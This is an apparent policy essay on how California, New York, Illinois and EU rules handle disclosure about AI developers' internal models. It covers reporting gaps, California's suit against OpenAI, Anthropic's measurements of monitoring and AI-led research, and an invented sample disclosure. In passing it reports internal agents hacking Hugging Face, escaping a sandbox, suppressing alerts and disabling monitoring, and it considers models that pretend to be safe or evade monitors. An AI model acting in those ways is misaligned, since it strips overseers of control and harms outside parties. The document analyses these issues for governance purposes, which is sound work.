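Developers who sign the Code agree to assess risks throughout the life of any model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for models that could do the most widespread harm. They give regulators two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework outlines the company's procedures. The Model Report, due when the developer places the model on the market, describes what the model can do and includes detailed test results. Developers must also report serious incidents involving these models, even if they never release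 them.

Kwon and Casper write that regulators mostly get only the high-level framework for models in purely internal use. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97. If putting an internal agent into service counts as placing its model on the market, developers should have to submit the detailed report too. Regulators in Europe would then see much more of the gap between internal and public models than those in California, but only if the EU enforces that reading.

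### Does a new harness or more reinforcement learning require a new report?

In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report.

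Further reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it can produce a modified version. If a developer trains a released model further on compaction, for example, it doesn't have to publish a report as long as only its staff use the result. If it releases the result, it has to publish a report only if the change counts as substantial under the developer's own criteria.

SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, so the natural reading is that the same weights in a new harness are the same model. The law's broad definition of an AI model as a "machine-based system" leaves some room to argue the opposite. Still, OpenAI could turn on retained reasoning for every customer and probably not have to file a new report with California, even if this raised scores as much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

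The EU's Code better reflects how agents work. Kwon and Casper report that its examples of changes that can require an updated Model Report include "access to additional tools" and more computing power when the model is used. A new harness often provides one or both. The developer must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has "materially undermined" its earlier argument that the model is safe. If a new harness moved a model from failing most hacking tests to passing them, a signatory could hardly deny that the change was material.

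| Law | Internal use alone | More RL on a released model | New harness, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Confidential summaries, on a schedule the developer can set | New public report if the developer deploys the result and its criteria count the change as substantial | Probably no new report |
| New York | Confidential summaries, on a schedule the state must accept | As in California | Probably no new report |
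| Illinois | Periodic summaries, with annual audits from 2028 | Public report if the developer deploys a substantially modified model | Probably no new report |
| EU | High-level framework and incident reports; possibly a Model Report | Updated Model Report if capabilities change materially | The same test, with new tools as a named example |

Under all four, whether training an interaction pattern is a reason to report depends on its effect on risk or the size of the modification. The developer makes the initial judgment on both.

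### Three gaps, and whether anything has closed them

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal models. Their analysis, published in January 2026 before Illinois passed its law, compares the European rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

Neither state law defines "extensively" in the phrase "use it extensively internally", so it's unclear how much internal use counts. A week-long trial of a checkpoint by ten researchers probably doesn't, and daily use by a whole engineering department probably does. A test in which hundreds of agents work together for about two and a half days, as in the attack on Hugging Face, is harder to classify. The federal proposal would let regulators demand code and weights from developers, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to release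 "outside the custody of the developer". A company could ignore the demand and keep using the model internally.

Nothing since January has settled what "extensively" means. New York's amendment kept the phrase, and Kwon and Casper had already accounted for the amended provisions. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The rulemaking section of New York's act might let its new office define the term.

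A report on an internal model can become outdated because the model keeps changing. Customers want a product to behave consistently, which gives developers a reason to release distinct versions, but internal models have no such customers. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single adjustment was big enough to report. For instance, if twenty updates each added one point to a score, the company could call each update minor even though the score had risen by twenty points.

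The phrases "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" in the state laws and "materially undermined" in the Code are at fault because they leave the judgment to the developer. Reports every three months reduce the problem, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Its staff could adopt a model and move on to the next within one reporting period, so the state would read about the first only after it had gone out of use. Illinois' auditors may be able to question how a company classified its changes, but they will audit only once a year.

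The required disclosures don't give regulators enough to check what developers tell them. The state laws require a "summary" of an internal assessment, not the test results behind it, and the Code's framework is likewise only a "high-level description". Officials could ask for more, but they first have to know there is something to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing.

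Employees could fill part of the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for complaints and protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds RL environments and has no safety duties might not qualify for that protection. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting.

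Later law has narrowed this gap more than the others. When Kwon and Casper wrote, neither state law provided for independent verification, but Illinois' audits will provide some from 2028. Officials will learn from New York's disclosure statements which companies develop frontier models, but not which models those companies use internally.

Kwon and Casper go too far in claiming that internal deployment produces no outside signals. By late 2026 the public knew of unreleased models from their mathematical proofs, from employees who talked to Axios, and from the attack on Hugging Face. But companies choose which proofs to publish, the employees' comments were a leak, and the attack was an accident, so none of these sources gives outsiders regular information about what internal models can do.

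### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attempt to investigate the Hugging Face attack shows how much officials can learn once they know what to ask about. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. He sued on 16 November.

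The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, OpenAI's own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

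The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards from internal models during training and experiments, although it includes them in the models it releases. It states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone or meets one of the law's other narrow tests, so OpenAI may not have had to report most of these to the state. The complaint further alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, and a duty to report is of little use for incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

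The complaint describes the models that OpenAI is developing as "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market", but its introduction gives no score or model name. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day, which makes the claim harder to interpret. If the state was referring to that model, the release closed part of the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has tested them yet. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. He pointed to its published technical and independent reports and said it had worked constructively with the attorney general. According to the same article, OpenAI disclosed in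 early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites this disclosure against the company. OpenAI had evidently published some damaging facts about its internal models, so the dispute is about whether it withheld others.

### What developers publish in practice

A system card can serve as the transparency report in California and New York, so the legal minimum for a card is easy to state. Five details would help a reader judge the internal-public gap and the effect of training on interaction patterns. The law requires none of them, and OpenAI's documents cover them unevenly:

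| Detail | Required in the public report | OpenAI's practice |
|---|---|---|
| RL environments | No | The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card states that training covered compaction; the launch announcement describes no environments or rewards |
| Harness used in tests | No | The GPT-5.6 card gives results at several effort levels; the Codex-Max announcement states that compaction was on |
| Checkpoint tested and checkpoint released | No | The GPT-5.6 card warns that OpenAI keeps revising its models and that scores may differ slightly between cards |
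| Internal use before release | No; assessments go to the state in confidence | The GPT-6.2 card has a section on internal deployment |
| Date of first internal use | No; only the release date | Public dates for GPT-6 Astra show only that it existed at least 24 days before its limited release |

OpenAI sometimes discloses more than the legal minimum. California law wouldn't have required the section on internal deployment in the GPT-6.2 card, or the July 2026 post in which OpenAI described pausing an internal model after it escaped its sandbox. But a company that volunteers information can also decide which models and incidents to write about.

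Anthropic's accounts of its unreleased models vary just as much in detail. Outsiders learned which harness and how many tokens were used for its number theory result in August 2026, but not which version of Claude helped with the Riemann proof in November. Neither case involved a release, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on the models.

California and New York forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could apply to some of the figures that OpenAI changed in its launch post for Astra. A cybersecurity score may bear on catastrophic risk, since the definition includes cyberattacks, but a hallucination rate usually doesn't. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the originals for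 five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A developer could easily defend a new method of training a model on compaction as a trade secret, but it wouldn't normally need to redact the method because nothing requires it to describe the method at all.

Even officials may not learn when staff began to use a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list what the public report must contain, but for internal use they require only a summary of the risk assessment. A developer could send this summary every quarter without stating which checkpoint it assessed or when its staff started using that checkpoint.

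## What more should developers disclose, and what speaks against it?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen questions that developers should answer about their internal models. The questions apply to any model that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too, so they would also cover a released model that staff run with unreleased features.

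The questions fall into four categories. Charnock and colleagues don't sort them one by one into public and private, and for now they would leave that choice to developers. For each category, though, they suggest what could safely go to everyone and what should go only to regulators or trusted evaluators:

| Category | Main questions | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models relate to released ones, and where are they ahead? How do they score on a few benchmarks? What share of internal computing do they use? | General summaries; the model's family, after a short delay | Detailed computing figures |
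| Usage | Which tasks do they do? How long do they work without human steering? How many changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Broad kinds of task | Where in the training process they work, and how independently |
| Safety mitigations | What controls apply, and how has the company tested them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment? | Methods of alignment training; an outline of the controls | Details of monitors and other safeguards |
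| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? How does the company respond to worrying behaviour? | An outline of the rules | Details of access and audits |

For companies that won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities: where internal models are ahead of public ones, what safeguards apply to them, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process human experts review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

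None of the fifteen questions mentions harnesses or interaction patterns. This is a problem for the questions about capabilities, because a developer could test its internal model in its own harness and the released model in a neutral one, then report the scores side by side. Part of the apparent lead would then come from the harness, as it did when reports compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than asking what tasks the model does and how the company monitors it. That makes sense for judging safety, but the date of first internal use is the simplest way to measure how far the public lags behind.

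### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published a measure of its progress that companies usually keep secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives results for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token of a text that OpenAI kept out of training:

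L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, e⁻ᴸ is the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token, per cent |
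|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit based partly on this measure, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

His chart also includes unreleased work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the chart shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to OpenAI's next internal model. Outsiders therefore have a number for part of OpenAI's lead, a number that the employees who spoke to Axios didn't give. But they can't use it to work out how well a model does any particular task. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities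 would appear at which value.

The figures describe the model before reinforcement learning, so they contain no information about interaction patterns. OpenAI could train a model on compaction for a year without changing its pretraining score. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Training on tools is part of that later work, but the chart doesn't show how large a part. The flat scores could also be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects a measurement problem, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

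A different tokenizer can change the score even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models have the same total error of 800 on a file. A model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that splits it into 800 has a log-perplexity of 1.00. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, OpenAI's test text. It reported a score of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, suggested that companies might in future divide the error by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They would also need a test text they can all use.

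### Anthropic's research index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built an index on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction under human supervision.

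By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance rated the level of automation.

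The rise is large enough that its direction is probably right, even though Claude rated its own company's use of Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this self-rating and the lack of a standard method across companies. Outsiders can't tell what caused the rise, because the index combines the effects of models and harnesses. Anthropic's staff got better models between February and August and may also have got better harnesses.

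The index also can't show how much faster the research goes. A reader of Redwood Research's blog had already objected in a comment that measuring the share of work done by AI ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. Suppose staff do 100 tasks, then have Claude lead 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before. A simple count would show Claude leading 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, although the original work is unchanged.

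METR's report of 5 November shows how much such measures can differ. After about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

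Anthropic's figures on oversight are easier to interpret. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 to people. An outsider can tell from this that people see only a tiny part of what the agents do, but not how many harmful actions both systems missed. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators check measurements like these.

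### Rivals, attackers, staff time and speed

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best case for secrecy when he defended the company's redactions to METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what had sped up the research was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If others went faster, the risks METR was worried about would get worse. The same argument applies to interaction patterns. If a company revealed that a new form of compaction had added 14 points on long tasks, its rivals would know what to work on even without knowing the method.

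A company can reduce this risk by publishing results without the method, as OpenAI did with its pretraining figures. It can also give a range, such as "between 10 and 20 points" instead of "14". Rivals learn a little less from the range, but evaluators still know not to test the model with compaction off. The company can also delay publication, but that makes the information less useful to everyone, so it makes most sense when regulators get the full version immediately.

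Policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that such figures can't be very sensitive, since OpenAI chose to publish them. That doesn't quite follow, because the same figure might reveal more about another company's plans. Mowshowitz adds that US securities law may make it risky for Anthropic to publish comparable figures soon after its stock market listing, but he still wants Anthropic to publish them once it can.

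Private reporting protects secrets but leaves the public dependent on whoever reads the private version. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private one and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Publishing this finding gave the public an important correction without revealing any method. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR itself thinks ideal. An outside check therefore only partly solves the problem, and it works better when the evaluator can publish at least its conclusion and a range.

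Information about safeguards is the most useful kind to attackers. A description of a monitor could help a hacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Even news of a large advance in capability might attract thieves. Acharya and Delaney describe internal models as "crown jewels" that adversaries want to steal. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish how they train their models to behave well but keep the workings of their monitors private. If companies keep monitors secret from everyone, however, weaknesses may go unnoticed. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses. Knowing whether a model was trained with compaction is much less useful to an attacker than knowing the rules its monitor follows.

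Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't estimated how much staff time reporting would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a procedure. Later reports could draw on the summaries that California and New York already require. Running difficult benchmarks every 90 days would take more work. They also cite a proposal to match the length of a report to the change in risk, so that a company whose internal models had hardly changed could mostly confirm its previous report.

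Internal models can change too quickly for quarterly reports to keep up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. By the end of October, a report written in July would have been missing two of them. Developers could instead report after every significant change, but this would help only if they judged significance fairly. A dated list of models would also be useful, because its old entries stay accurate. For instance, if the July model was still unreleased on 5 November, outsiders could tell from the list that Anthropic had finished training it at least three months before any public release.

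A harder objection is that a company required to publish bad results has a reason not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, which protect a company's reputation with the public but not with regulators. Specifying a few tests in advance would probably work better, because a missing result would then be visible.

### Should developers hold their best models back?

In a mid-2026 post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, warns that some safety measures make the gap between internal and public models more dangerous. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026 and which was still not public four months later. The group recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows training and internal use.

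If a company uses an internal model to build its successor, and that model has harmful goals or serves only a small group of people, it may pass those goals on. A safety test before the successor's release could then come too late, because the successor might pretend to be safe, or competition might push the company to release it anyway. Meanwhile, outside researchers and officials would have less chance to learn what such models can do. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress hasn't sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos, but that the internal models show that it has.

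The post acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, particularly in biology, where defence is harder than in cybersecurity. Public models also help rivals speed up their AI research, which the post considers possibly the biggest drawback of release. Its author is "far from confident" that the benefits of release outweigh the drawbacks. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the AI Futures authors would still prefer companies to release it to the public before using it for that research. They believe limited release to selected partners misses most of the benefits.

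Some of Mills's sources instead favour keeping models internal. Outsiders could still get access through products for business, science and mathematics. A mathematician, for example, might receive a proof without being able to direct the model towards a cyberattack. This would make misuse harder, but the model could still cause harm inside the company, and outside researchers would have little chance to study it directly.

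The two sides' arguments imply different disclosures, though neither side lists them. Those who want a small gap need public information on when staff started using each model, how far it is ahead of public models, whether it helps to build its successor, and when the company expects to release it. Those who would keep models internal need strong evidence that internal use is safe: who can use the model, what the monitors catch, and whether an outside evaluator has tried to defeat them. More of this evidence would have to stay private, for the reasons already given. The case for an outside check is stronger if a model is never released, because ordinary users would never find the faults the company missed.

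### Six lines for an imagined model

*Understanding AI Benchmarks* lists the model, settings, harness and scoring as the ingredients of a score. A disclosure about an interaction pattern should cover these and also the training. In the following invented disclosure, a developer has trained an internal model, X, with a new form of compaction. The developer's newest public model is W.

| Disclosure | What an evaluator could do with it |
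|---|---|
| **Model:** X, final weights of 2 March, from the same pretrained model as W | Request these exact weights and use W as the nearest public comparison |
| **Training:** reinforcement learning with the new compaction on; the final reward also trained the summaries | Test X with compaction on, and check whether its summaries hide errors |
| **Harness:** in-house version 4.1, which compacts at 160,000 tokens; outside programmers can't use this compaction yet | Request the harness, or treat scores from other harnesses as possible underestimates |
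| **Scores:** 200 software tasks, high reasoning effort, three runs, cheating counted as failure. X: 62 per cent with the new compaction, 48 without. W: 45 with, 40 without | Repeat the test and estimate what newer weights and compaction each contribute |
| **Internal use:** since 9 March, for coding and building RL environments, up to six hours without human input | Measure the lag when X comes out, and choose tasks of a similar length |
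| **Outside check:** a named evaluator repeated the tests and read a sample of training rollouts | See which claims still depend on the developer's word |

The fourth line is the most informative. The developer's staff get 62 per cent from X with the new compaction, while the public gets 40 from W without it, a gap of 22 points. Newer weights alone would add 8 points and compaction alone would add 5. The remaining 9 appear only when the two come together:

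(62 − 48) − (45 − 40) = 9 points

If the developer gave outside programmers the new compaction but kept X internal, the programmers' score would rise from 40 to 45 per cent. Without the control model from the two-by-two experiment, an evaluator couldn't attribute all 9 points to training with compaction, but the disclosure would still be far more useful than a single score of 62.

The developer knows most of this before it writes the report, and the main extra costs are running both models with compaction on and off and paying for the outside check. If it worried about rivals, it could give regulators the second and fourth lines in full and publish only that X had trained with compaction and gained 10 to 20 points from it. It wouldn't have to reveal its RL environments, the prompt for the summaries or the calculation that assigns credit to them, which a rival would need to copy the training.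 Publishing the date in the fifth line has a precedent, since the public knows when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos.
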